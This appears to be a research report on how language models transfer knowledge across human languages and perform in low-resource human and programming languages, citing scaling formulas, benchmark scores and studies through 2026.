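A model can fail at a skill made entirely of common parts if it doesn't perform each part reliably enough. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps and any mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes the procedure 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A modest improvement in general reliability could therefore make many rare procedures feasible at about the same time, without any new text about them. The model would still learn the necessary facts in order of how often they appear in text, unless developers added more text about them or used reinforcement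 learning to teach the missing skills.

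## How training in one language improves another

Comparing languages is a good way to measure how far plentiful text in one area can make up for a shortage in another, because the same content appears in many languages. A model has to learn Swahili grammar from Swahili text, but it could learn arithmetic from English text and then use it to answer questions in Swahili. If it does, the model may not be as far behind in a language with little training data as we would expect from that language's share of the data.

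### What languages share inside a model

Tokens are the simplest thing two languages can share. Spanish and Portuguese use the same alphabet and many of the same word fragments, so training on one also adjusts parameters that the model uses for the other. English and Persian have different scripts and almost no vocabulary in common, so a model trained on both has to learn that two separate sets of tokens refer to the same things.

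Language models learn to represent at least some concepts in a form that several languages share. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company developed. They report that English, French and Chinese share some of the model's features, which are internal patterns of activity that respond to particular concepts.

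Outsiders don't know what text Claude trained on, so they can't tell how sharing depends on the mixture. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. For each feature $f$, they worked out the share $p_l(f)$ of its activity that came from each language $l$, and then the entropy of those shares:

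$$H(f)=-\sum_{l} p_l(f)\log p_l(f)$$

The score is zero for a feature that responds to only one language and highest for one that responds equally to all five. A model processes text through a series of layers. In the 12-layer models, features in the middle layers had high scores, while those in the first and last layers were more specific to one language. A model trained without English showed the same pattern, so the shared features aren't simply English features that the model reuses for other languages.

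A model that shares concepts across languages can still perform better in some languages than in others. Harrasse and colleagues found that their tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, even though they had built it from equal amounts of text in all five languages. The model's first few layers then put the words back together. When the model succeeded in English but failed in another language, the features that produce the output language were often weak.

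In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) tested an extreme case in which languages share no tokens. They made up to eight copies of a tokenizer's vocabulary, each with its own token numbers, and divided English web text evenly among them. Each copy acted as an artificial language with the same grammar and content as the others. A model with 42 million parameters took five times as many training steps to reach the same loss with eight languages as with one, although a model that learned the correspondence between them could have learned all eight about as fast as one.

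The disadvantage disappeared when the researchers gave matching tokens the same starting values. The models could therefore share what they learned across languages, but ordinary training didn't lead them to do it. Real languages probably make sharing easier, since they have some names, numerals and borrowed words in common. In Howe and Wingate's experiments with real languages, small models shared some of what they learned, but almost nothing early in training.

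### How much another language's text is worth

To measure the benefit, Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They call the resulting formula ATLAS. It begins with a standard equation for loss:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that no model could remove, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants estimated from the experiments. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it gets more data. ATLAS differs in how it counts the data. For a target language $t$, the effective amount is

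$$D_{\text{eff}}=S(D_t)+\sum_{i}\tau_i\,S(D_i)+\tau_{\text{other}}\,S(D_{\text{other}})$$

$D_t$ is the number of training tokens in the target language. $S$ is the rule described earlier for repeated text, under which each extra pass over the same text adds less. The sum covers the three languages that appeared most often with the target language in the training mixtures, each with its own weight $\tau_i$. All remaining languages share one weight.

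Suppose a language has 1 billion tokens, the model trains on them once, and the mixture also contains 100 billion English tokens with a weight of 0.02 (all numbers here are invented). The English text counts as 2 billion tokens of the target language, which brings the effective total to 3 billion. If $\beta$ is 0.3, the data term falls to $3^{-0.3}$, or 72%, of its previous value. With $\lambda=0.5$ in the repetition rule, repeating the original billion tokens instead would keep the effective total below 3 billion, no matter how many times the model trained on them.

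A language with 100 billion tokens of its own would also gain 2 billion from the English text, but its data term would fall by less than 1%. The gap in effective data between the two languages would shrink from 100-fold to 34-fold. This transfer helps small languages much more than large ones, though it doesn't change which has more data.

The experiments show how much these extra terms improve predictions of loss:

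| Text that the formula counts | Overall fit ($R^2$) | Fit on unseen mixtures ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| The target language only | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Plus all other languages, with one shared weight | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Plus separate weights for three languages | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Nearly all the improvement in overall fit comes from adding the total amount of other text as a variable. But knowing which languages are in a new mixture helps predict its results.

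### Which languages help each other

Longpre and colleagues also scored pairs of languages. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 42 billion tokens of the target language and noted its loss. They then trained another model on an equal mix of the target and a second language, and found the total number of tokens, $\sigma$, that it needed to reach the same loss. The score is

$$2-\frac{\sigma}{42\text{ billion}}$$

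If the second language has no effect, the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, and the score is zero. If it needs 63 billion, the score is 0.5, because the second language has replaced a quarter of the target-language text. A negative score means the second language interfered, so the model needed more target-language text than if it had trained on the target language alone.

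The researchers measured 80 pairs this way and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 matrix from other training results. Among the 30 languages in their main comparison, English was one of the five best sources for 19, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Close relatives such as Swedish and Norwegian helped each other. Less predictably, Hebrew was a top source for 11 languages. Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other language.

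A shared script made the largest difference. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for other pairs. Both averages are negative, so interference was common even between languages that shared a script. The invented weight of 0.02 therefore describes a helpful source, as English often is, and shouldn't be taken as typical of any two languages. Across all the pairs, how much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much it was helped in return (the correlation was −0.11).

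When a language has little text, training on other languages can help for a long time. Longpre and colleagues also compared training a model from scratch on one language with fine-tuning a multilingual model on it. The fine-tuned model performed better until training reached 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

### The cost of adding languages

Every language also takes up some of the model's capacity, so adding more of them can make a model worse at each one. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues describe it with a second formula, for models that train on equal amounts of $K$ languages:

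$$L=L_\infty+A\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}}+B\frac{K^{\psi}}{D_t^{\beta}}$$

The estimates are 0.11 for $\phi$ and −0.04 for $\psi$. Quadrupling the number of languages increases the middle term, which represents limited capacity, by about 16% ($4^{0.11} \approx 1.16$). It also reduces the data term by about 5%, because training in one language improves performance in others.

The penalty shrinks as models grow because $N^\alpha$ divides the middle term, so the 16% increase applies to a smaller number. To quadruple the number of languages without reducing performance in any of them, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many training tokens in total. Each language would then have 32% less text than before, but transfer from the other languages would compensate for the loss.

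These estimates come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, trained on mixtures that gave every language equal weight, which is far from how developers usually train. If the formula holds for models hundreds of times larger, limited capacity gives developers little reason to leave a language out. But the formula predicts average loss, and a model can get much better at predicting Swahili text without being able to recall in Swahili a fact it learned in English.

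### Facts that models recall in only one language

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) found early evidence of this problem in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*. They made a mixed-language version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, by translating each question and each answer option into a randomly chosen European language. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 68.6%, even though it could translate between those languages nearly as well as Google Translate.

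Some of that drop probably came from the models' tendency to avoid options that weren't in English, rather than from a lack of knowledge. They scored higher than usual when the only translated option was a wrong one. Chua and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on unrelated text in a mixture of languages reduced the gap. That text presumably taught the models few of the facts being tested, so they must already have known some of the answers they had missed.

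Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) designed a more direct test, *ECLeKTic*. They looked for Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, wrote 384 questions from them, and translated each question into the other 11. One question was who usually dubs Brad Pitt's characters in German films. The answer, Tobias Meister, is well known on the German web but hardly mentioned elsewhere. The researchers assumed that a fact missing from a language's Wikipedia is also rare in that language's training text, but they couldn't check this for commercial models.

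When models answered correctly in the original language, even the best of them, GPT-4o, was right in the other languages only 67% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 65%, with large differences between pairs of languages. It transferred all the facts it knew in German to Indonesian, an unrelated language with the same alphabet, but only 23.5% of those it knew in Portuguese to Japanese. (There were only 16 German questions and 28 Portuguese ones, so the exact figures mean little.)

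Newer models are much better at transferring reasoning from one language to another, but not clearly better at transferring facts. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7. They asked each question ten times in each language and calculated how reliably a correct answer in the source language predicted a correct answer in the others. A score of 100 would mean the model did equally well in the source language and the other language.

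On grade-school mathematics, the median score rose from 90 for older models to 97 for newer ones, and on a harder academic test it rose from 75 to 93. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers put the newer models that had improved least in the older group, but they report that progress also appears when they divide the models strictly by date. They found no such progress on ECLeKTic. Script also mattered on that test, where the average score was 79.1 for languages that shared a script and 61.7 for those that didn't. It made almost no difference on the two reasoning tests.

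Larger models may know more facts without transferring a larger share of them. On the ECLeKTic benchmark, OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model answered 25.4% of translated questions correctly, compared with 18.0% for the 20-billion version. Bajpai and colleagues gave both a transfer score of about 82, so the larger model's advantage came from knowing more facts in the source languages.

None of these tests controlled what the models had trained on, but Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) did so in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They continued training an English model with 572 million parameters on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. For one version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts. The models then had to choose the right answer in Persian from five similar options.

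| Training | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| English only | 26.0% |
| English, then Persian without the test subjects | 32.4% |
| English, then all the Persian text | 46.6% |
| English, then Persian with a similar amount of other text deleted | 47.2% |

English knowledge could therefore account for at most about 6 of the 21 points the model gained from training on all the Persian text. The last row shows that the shortfall came from losing the relevant sentences, not from having less text overall.

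Transfer also depended on how common the subject was in English. Among facts the model got right in English, those about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions showed little improvement in Persian over the English-only model. For subjects with between 100,000 and 10 million mentions, the model was right in Persian 46% to 51% of the time. Part of this pattern probably comes from guessing. The model got only 21% of facts about Persian subjects right in English, about chance with five options, so it had little knowledge of them to transfer. Either way, English text didn't help with facts that were also rare in English. The experiment covers one small model and two languages with different scripts, and transfer may be easier between more similar languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese.

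Poor language skills don't seem to explain these failures. *Skill Issue* (2026) cites research in which models with 100 million parameters matched 70-billion-parameter models on linguistic skills, which suggests that grammar takes few parameters to learn. Failure to recognise foreign names isn't the main cause either. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) began each model's reasoning with the name of the question's subject in the source language. Accuracy rose by only 2.1 points on average when the scripts differed and by 0.5 when they were the same.

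Many of the missing facts are stored in the model but hard to recall, like the rare Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues studied. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) improved recall on ECLeKTic by having models explore their stored knowledge in other languages before answering. The method also helped with facts that appeared in the language of the question. Supplying the source text helps far more. Gemini 2.0 Flash's transfer score rose from 62% to 96% when Goldman and colleagues gave it the relevant article in the original language. A model that can't recall in English what it learned from a Japanese service manual may still answer correctly if the user supplies the manual in Japanese.

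## How far low-resource languages trail English

A low-resource language has little text available for training, but transfer from English makes up for some of the shortage. On exam questions translated from English, the best models score almost as well in low-resource languages as they do in English. The gap is wider when a model has to write in the language or answer questions about topics covered mostly in that language.

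### Translated exam questions

In 2023, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on machine translations of MMLU in 26 languages, and in 24 of them the model beat the English score of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. A longer record comes from Anthropic's *Multilingual Support*, a documentation page that gives Claude's scores in English and 14 other languages. Here are some scores from its successive editions, as percentages of the same model's English score:

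| Model | Test | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | Human-translated MMLU | 96.9% | 89.3% | 83.9% | 64.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Human-translated MMLU | 97.5% | 95.8% | 87.1% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Human-translated MMLU | 98.1% | 96.8% | 89.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Human-translated MMLU | 96.4% | 92.4% | 78.3% | 52.7% |
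| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Global-MMLU | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |

In the edition Anthropic still had online in June 2026, the best Yoruba figure was 80.3%, for Claude Opus 4.1. By November, it was 98.5%, for Claude Fable 5.2. Some of that increase probably comes from changes to the test. The older editions used professional translations. Global-MMLU combines human and machine translations in 42 languages, according to *Global MMLU* (2024), so its Yoruba questions may differ from earlier ones.

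The newer models also reasoned at their highest effort setting, and reasoning helps models recall facts. Anthropic excluded questions that went unanswered or that its safety filters blocked. These made up as much as 1.7% of the questions for each score, slightly more than the 1.5% by which Fable 5.2's Yoruba score trails its English score.

Progress was slower when the test stayed the same. Anthropic reported 76.7% in Yoruba for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.4% for its successor, Sonnet 4, and 79.7% for the next model, Sonnet 4.5.

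These figures also imply that Yoruba trailed English by at least a year at the level of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that scored 81.5% in English in late 2024. About a year later, none of the Claude models in Anthropic's table could match that score in Yoruba. Opus 4.1 would have scored only 80.3% in Yoruba even if its English score had been perfect. The lag was longer if an earlier Claude model had already reached 81.5% in English.

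### Small gaps in scores can mean large gaps in errors

A score ratio near 100% can make two languages look closer than they are. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.1% in English and 86.7% in French, so its French score was 96.2% of its English score, but it made 34% more errors in French (13.3% of questions, compared with 9.9% in English).

If $a$ is the accuracy in English and $r$ is the ratio between the two scores, the model's error rate in the other language, divided by its error rate in English, is

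$$\frac{1-ra}{1-a}$$

The same ratio means a larger relative difference in errors as the English score rises. At 95% in English, a ratio of 96.2% would mean 72% more errors. Anthropic's current table gives only ratios, so the English scores have to be assumed. If Opus 5.5 scores between 90% and 95% in English, its Yoruba ratio of 96.3% means 33% to 70% more errors. For Fable 5.2, the same assumption gives 14% to 29% more.

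Guessing also inflates the ratio at low scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 37.6% of the Yoruba questions correctly, 46% of its English score. Guessing among the four options would get 25%, and if we subtract 25 points from both scores, the ratio falls to 22%. The ratios therefore understate both the gap in 2024 and how much of it models have closed since.

### Independent tests of understanding

Anthropic tested its own models, but outside researchers have also found that the best models do nearly as well in most other languages as in English. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local exams and licence tests, and used GPT-5.5 to translate each one into English. On questions whose answers don't depend on place, such as those about physics, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored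 1 to 6 points higher in the original language than in English.

Translation errors may have lowered the English scores, because people did not check all the translations. An average over 91 languages can also hide a few very poor results. Even so, if these models had trouble reading most of the languages, they should have done better on the English versions, as most of the open models did. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 37.5% in the original languages and 53.8% in English.

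*Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday practical knowledge, is a better source on the worst cases. Its latest edition covers models from 2026. One part asks the same 103 English questions in 131 languages and dialects, using translations corrected by native speakers. The best model answered at least 90% of the questions correctly in 125 of the 131.

The worst results were all in Nigerian languages. The highest score in each was 33% in Ekpeye, 37% in Idoma, 60% in Isoko and 66% in Urhobo. Guessing would give 25%. Google's Gemini models drafted the translations, and the drafts in Ekpeye, Idoma and Urhobo needed the most correction. Native speakers changed about 274 characters per question in Ekpeye, compared with an average of 25 across all the languages.

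Open models trail in many more languages. Gemma 4 31B, the best open model in the comparison, averaged 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African languages.

### Translating and writing

Earlier tests in African languages included both multiple-choice tasks, which require a model only to read the language, and tasks that require it to write. *IrokoBench* (2024) tested logical inference, exam questions and mathematics. GPT-4o averaged 59.0%, and the gap between African languages and English was as large as 28 points. *AfroBench* (2023) covered 64 African languages and 15 tasks, and its later editions include GPT-4o. All the language models it tested did worse than systems fine-tuned for the task.

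*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that the gap between African languages and English depended on the task. Google's Gemini 2.0 could identify the topic of a text in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda or Amharic about as well as in English. Translating from English or French into African languages was notably harder than the other tasks.

Translation is difficult to score in rare languages because few people or programs can judge the result. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) avoided this problem with round-trip translation, in which 53 models translated English sentences into 29 languages and then back into English. Three other models compared the result with the original English and scored how much of the meaning had survived. *M-GATE* rescaled these scores to run from 0 to 1.

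On the 50 hardest sentences, the models averaged 0.88 in German and 0.89 in Portuguese, but only 0.29 in Fijian, 0.30 in Quechua and 0.31 in Guarani. The trend for the ten languages with the least support rose from 0.33 for the earliest models, from 2024, to 0.51 for the latest, from mid-2026. The best recent models reached about 0.74 in these languages.

The judges never read the Fijian, so round-trip scores are only indirect evidence of how well a model writes. The scores measure how much meaning survives translation in both directions. A model could write Fijian that no native speaker would accept and still recover the English meaning, or it could write a good translation and garble it when translating back.

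*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) found a similar gap in a separate round-trip test. Leading open models scored above 88 out of 100 on groups of high-resource languages and below 50 on groups of low-resource ones. Translators generally consider a score above 80 good enough to use. The models' round-trip scores also closely matched users' ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But this comparison covered only six models and seven widely used languages, so it doesn't show that the scores would match Quechua speakers' ratings.

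Direct tests of grammar also show a wide gap. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested six families of open models on telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, where guessing gives 50%. The largest Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 models got almost 99% right in the best-resourced languages. In the group of languages with the least text, every family scored between 60% and 69%.

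None of these studies tested speech or long, open-ended writing, so they can't show how well a model would hold a spoken conversation in Yoruba or draft a letter in Quechua.

### Whether data share still predicts skill

Burkert and colleagues also compared their translation scores with each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl. The correlation between the average score and the logarithm of the share was 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 0.94. The correlation was similar within the Indo-European family (0.86) and among the other languages (0.84), which suggests that it doesn't arise just because related languages often have similar amounts of text and similar grammar.

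That figure combines models released over two years, so it can't show whether the link is weakening. Studies that calculate the correlation separately for each generation of models are hard to find, and even those could miss the change, because a correlation measures how closely scores follow data share rather than how much a model's score falls when a language has less data. If every language's shortfall from a perfect score halved, the correlation would stay the same.

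Burkert and colleagues' high-resource languages, excluding English, have about 2,000 times the web share of their low-resource ones, comparing geometric means. In their trends, the gap between the two groups' scores fell from 0.49 with the earliest models to 0.34 with the latest. We estimate that each tenfold drop in web share lowered scores by about 0.15 points with the earliest models and 0.10 with the latest.

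Some of this narrowing was almost inevitable, because scores for high-resource languages started at 0.82 and had little room to improve. But low-resource scores also rose substantially, so this ceiling doesn't explain all of the narrowing. The estimate is rough because few of the models came out before 2025 and the mix of companies changed over time.

Data share still predicts which languages come last, even where the gap is now small. In every edition of Anthropic's table, every model scores lowest in Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba, which probably have the least web text of the 14 languages. Fable 5.2 scores only 1.3 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in Spanish, its best language of the 14.

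Reasoning probably accounts for part of the change. It improved translation in all 27 of Burkert and colleagues' comparisons between a model with and without reasoning, by 0.05 on average. Developers may also have trained on a larger share of low-resource text than the web contains. Skill would then follow web share less closely but still depend on the share in the training mixture. Maltese may be an example. It scored about 0.74 with only 0.003% of Common Crawl's pages, possibly because the European Union publishes official translations in it.

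Among open models, the link between a language's data and its scores remains strong. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages and sorted the languages into five groups by available resources. Average scores rose with each step up in resources, from 0.42 in the group with the fewest to 0.70 in the group with the most. The best predictor of a language's score was how closely the model's internal patterns for it resembled those for English. Data share could still be the cause, because more text in a language could help a model form those patterns.

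Romanou and colleagues found that larger open models were more accurate overall, but found no reliable evidence that these models had a smaller gap between English and the original languages.

### Questions from local exams and everyday life

A translated test has the same questions in every language. A Yoruba version of MMLU still contains questions about American law, so a model can learn the content from English text and needs only enough Yoruba to understand the question. *Global MMLU* labelled a sample of 2,850 questions to separate out those that depend on culture, and found that 792 required knowledge of a culture, a place or a dialect. But those questions came from the English test, whose content Romanou and colleagues class as centred on the United States.

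In *The Art of Asking* (2025), five models trained for the study scored 3 to 7 points lower on culturally sensitive questions than on the others. The paper gives these results only for English, German and Spanish, so they don't show how low-resource languages compare. Since all three are high-resource languages, the difference may just mean that the culturally sensitive questions are harder.

Exams written in each country are a better test of local knowledge. *INCLUDE* (2024) gathered 197,243 questions from 1,926 of them in 44 languages. For the larger *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou and colleagues sorted the questions by the kind of knowledge they require. Here are three models' average scores:

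| Type of question | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere, such as physics | 81.1% | 78.7% | 77.0% |
| Answer varies by region, such as speed limits | 77.7% | 76.2% | 75.9% |
| Widely documented fact about a region | 86.4% | 86.1% | 83.3% |
| Fact found mostly in local sources | 75.2% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| Fact found mostly in local sources, asked in English | 63.3% | 63.4% | 60.8% |

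Across four commercial models, accuracy was 14.5 points lower for facts found mostly in local sources than for widely documented ones, probably because the local facts rarely appear in the training text. The language of the questions can't explain the gap, since the models did even worse on the English versions. That further drop fits earlier findings that models often can't recall in one language what they learned in another, though poor translations of local terms could also cause it.

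The size of the gap is less certain. GPT-5.5 sorted the questions into categories, and people who labelled a sample chose the same category 76% of the time. GPT-5.5 may have put some questions in the local category partly because they seemed obscure. Some categories may also be harder for people than others, and the comparison has no human scores to check this.

For 13.6% of the questions about regional facts, a group of 23 models did no better than guessing in either language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of these questions. Romanou and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that the models lack this knowledge. Some of the questions may also have wrong answer keys, which would make every model fail.

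Everyday knowledge provides a clearer comparison with people. In another part of *Global PIQA*, contributors wrote questions in their own languages that an average native speaker could probably answer, many of them about local food, customs or household objects. In Lingala, the best model scored 92% on the translated questions and 72% on the local ones. In Plateau Malagasy, the scores were 95% and 76%.

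The drop is larger than it looks, because the translated questions had four options and the local ones only two. With 100 local questions per language, each score could be off by about nine points, which isn't enough to explain a drop of around 20. If native speakers would get nearly all of these questions right, no model in the comparison had reached the level of an ordinary Lingala speaker, even though the best one could evidently read Lingala well.

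### Whether the gap has closed or moved

Skorobogat and colleagues argue that progress on multilingual tests mostly reflects better reasoning and recall. They found that models usually reason in English whatever the language of the question, and that most errors on translated mathematics and local exams came from faulty logic or missing facts. In Bengali, over 96% of one model's errors on *INCLUDE* came from gaps in its knowledge. If they are right, a model's Bengali scores can rise a lot without its written Bengali improving.

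The translation results only partly support that view. Low-resource languages improved in translation too, and multiple-choice answers can't explain that improvement. Models were already weak at translating into African languages in 2024, so it's misleading to say that the gap moved to harder tasks. The gap existed in both reading and writing, and it has narrowed more slowly in writing.

Neither side of this argument has much evidence on the languages with the least text. *M-GATE* left out languages without a settled written standard, and *Global PIQA* needed native speakers who could write and check its questions. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) counts 2,191 languages with very little digital presence. It tested three models with questions about the world's languages, and all three were less accurate about languages with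 less digital support. GPT-4o was the most accurate overall, but its lead was largest for the best-resourced languages.

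## Programming languages with little public code

Programming languages allow a cleaner comparison than human languages. Researchers can set the same problem in Python and in Racket, and a computer can check whether each answer works. The problem is about equally hard in both languages, but Python has far more public code. In July 2025, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had about 21.5 million public repositories (projects) in Python and 22,200 in Racket.

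### The same exercises in 19 languages

*MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) translated two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, into 18 other languages. Each exercise gives a function's name, its inputs and a description of what it should do. The model writes the function, and hidden tests check it. The researchers therefore had to translate only the exercises and tests, not the solutions, which took a program of about 200 lines for each language. A model's score is the probability that a single attempt passes every test.

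In a comparison of three models, OpenAI's Codex was the strongest, scoring 45.9% on HumanEval in Python and about two points higher in JavaScript. It did best on average in the most common languages, but scored nearly as well in some rare ones. For example, it scored above 40% in Lua, its ninth-best language, although Lua accounted for only 0.2% of GitHub activity.

Differences of a few points between languages may have little to do with training data. For example, Codex scored 8 points lower on the Perl exercises when they didn't name the function's inputs. A low loss on a language's code also didn't guarantee good programs. JavaScript and TypeScript were among Codex's best languages for writing programs, though an earlier study found that it predicted existing code in those two languages worst.

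### Languages newer than the models

Languages that researchers usually call low-resource, such as Lua and R, still appear in modern training collections, as *CangjieBench* (2026) points out. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, therefore added two newer languages, Gleam and MoonBit. Both had their first stable release in 2024, after the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini ended. Here are those models' scores on 227 hard problems, without documentation or the chance to run code:

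| Language | GitHub repositories, July 2025 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21.5 million | 77.7% | 88.9% |
| Java | 18.7 million | 59.3% | 86.4% |
| R | 981,000 | 55.0% | 80.1% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65.4% | 69.1% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 53.8% | 84.0% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52.4% | 73.2% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32.3% | 52.1% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9% | 1.1% |

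Between Python and Racket, the number of repositories falls about 1,000-fold and o3-mini's score falls by 37 points. Gleam has about an eighth as many repositories as Racket, and o3-mini scores almost zero in it. The true drop in training data was larger than eightfold, because GitHub had only 560 Gleam repositories before March 2024 (and seven for MoonBit). Even so, the pattern looks more like a threshold than a steady decline.

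Above that threshold, models do not reliably perform better in languages with more repositories. GPT-4o did better in Lua than in R, which has nearly twice as many repositories. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua benefits from its similarity to Python.

o3-mini reasons before it answers and GPT-4o doesn't, although their training data ended in the same month. Across the five languages from R to Racket, o3-mini averaged 72% and GPT-4o 52%. In Gleam and MoonBit, o3-mini had no real advantage. Reasoning seems to help a model use a language it partly knows, though the two models may also differ in other ways.

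Most failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors, where the program broke the language's grammar. Syntax errors made up about two thirds of GPT-4o's failures, and up to 90% of o3-mini's in Gleam. In the more common languages, they typically made up less than 10% of failures, except in Java, where the share was about 30%. On the easier exercises, the models sometimes scored as high as 20% in the two new languages, because some code, such as `return l * l * l`, is the same in MoonBit as in Java.

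Giagnorio and colleagues also tried supplying the missing text. Five similar code examples in the prompt reduced syntax errors by 15%, and relevant documentation reduced them by 9%. They then trained two open models further on 28 million tokens of Gleam and 14 million of MoonBit, and these models reached nearly 15% on the hard problems. None of the four models they had tested without such training exceeded about 1%. This is good evidence that a lack of text caused many of the failures, since the problems hadn't changed. (Developers can also make their own text by translating Python programs into a rare language, an approach that *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes.)

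Most programming work involves changing a large existing project, which these short exercises don't test. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) tests whether a model can fix real problems reported in public projects. It has 1,632 tasks in seven languages, according to *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026), and a similar test, SWE-bench Multilingual, has 300 tasks in nine. Such tests are more realistic but less useful for studying data share, because the tasks in each language come from different projects and may not be equally hard. They also concentrate on popular languages. Rust, for example, which supplies 239 of the Multi-SWE-bench tasks, has about a million repositories on GitHub.

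### Obscure languages, with and without an interpreter

FORM is a language for manipulating very long algebraic formulas, used mainly by particle physicists. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models with 8 billion to 756 billion parameters on FORM without giving them documentation. On a test that relied on expressions unique to FORM, none of the models wrote a program with valid syntax. The open model GLM-5.3 completed 46.9% of a second test, whose 32 problems were closer to general symbolic programming, which models can learn from other languages.

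Documentation doesn't always help models much. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models full documentation for five languages that are difficult by design. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight single-character commands, Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid, and Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The benchmark has 80 problems, ranging from adding two numbers to standard algorithms, and the best models solved all of them in Python. One of the researchers solved most of the problems in the five languages using only the documentation and an interpreter to run the code.

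Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, set the same problems for coding agents. An agent is a model that can edit files and run programs as it works. These agents could run their code as often as they liked and submit up to three answers to each problem. Here are the scores for GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting:

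| Language | GitHub repositories with its tag | One attempt | Up to five attempts, with error messages | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% | 1.2% | Not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it themselves. They then ran the generated code and corrected the generator. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program directly, and it failed the tests. The model then wrote a Python generator that produced a working program of 24,500 characters. When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. Generators in JavaScript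 or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python. Generators therefore let the agents do much of the task in a common language.

An interpreter doesn't help every model this much. The EsoLang-Bench website reports an earlier result in which the best agent solved only 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems. In the later study, even with unlimited runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7% across four languages and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%. All six agents in that study scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real Python projects, so agents with similar Python scores can differ greatly in how well they cope with an unfamiliar language.

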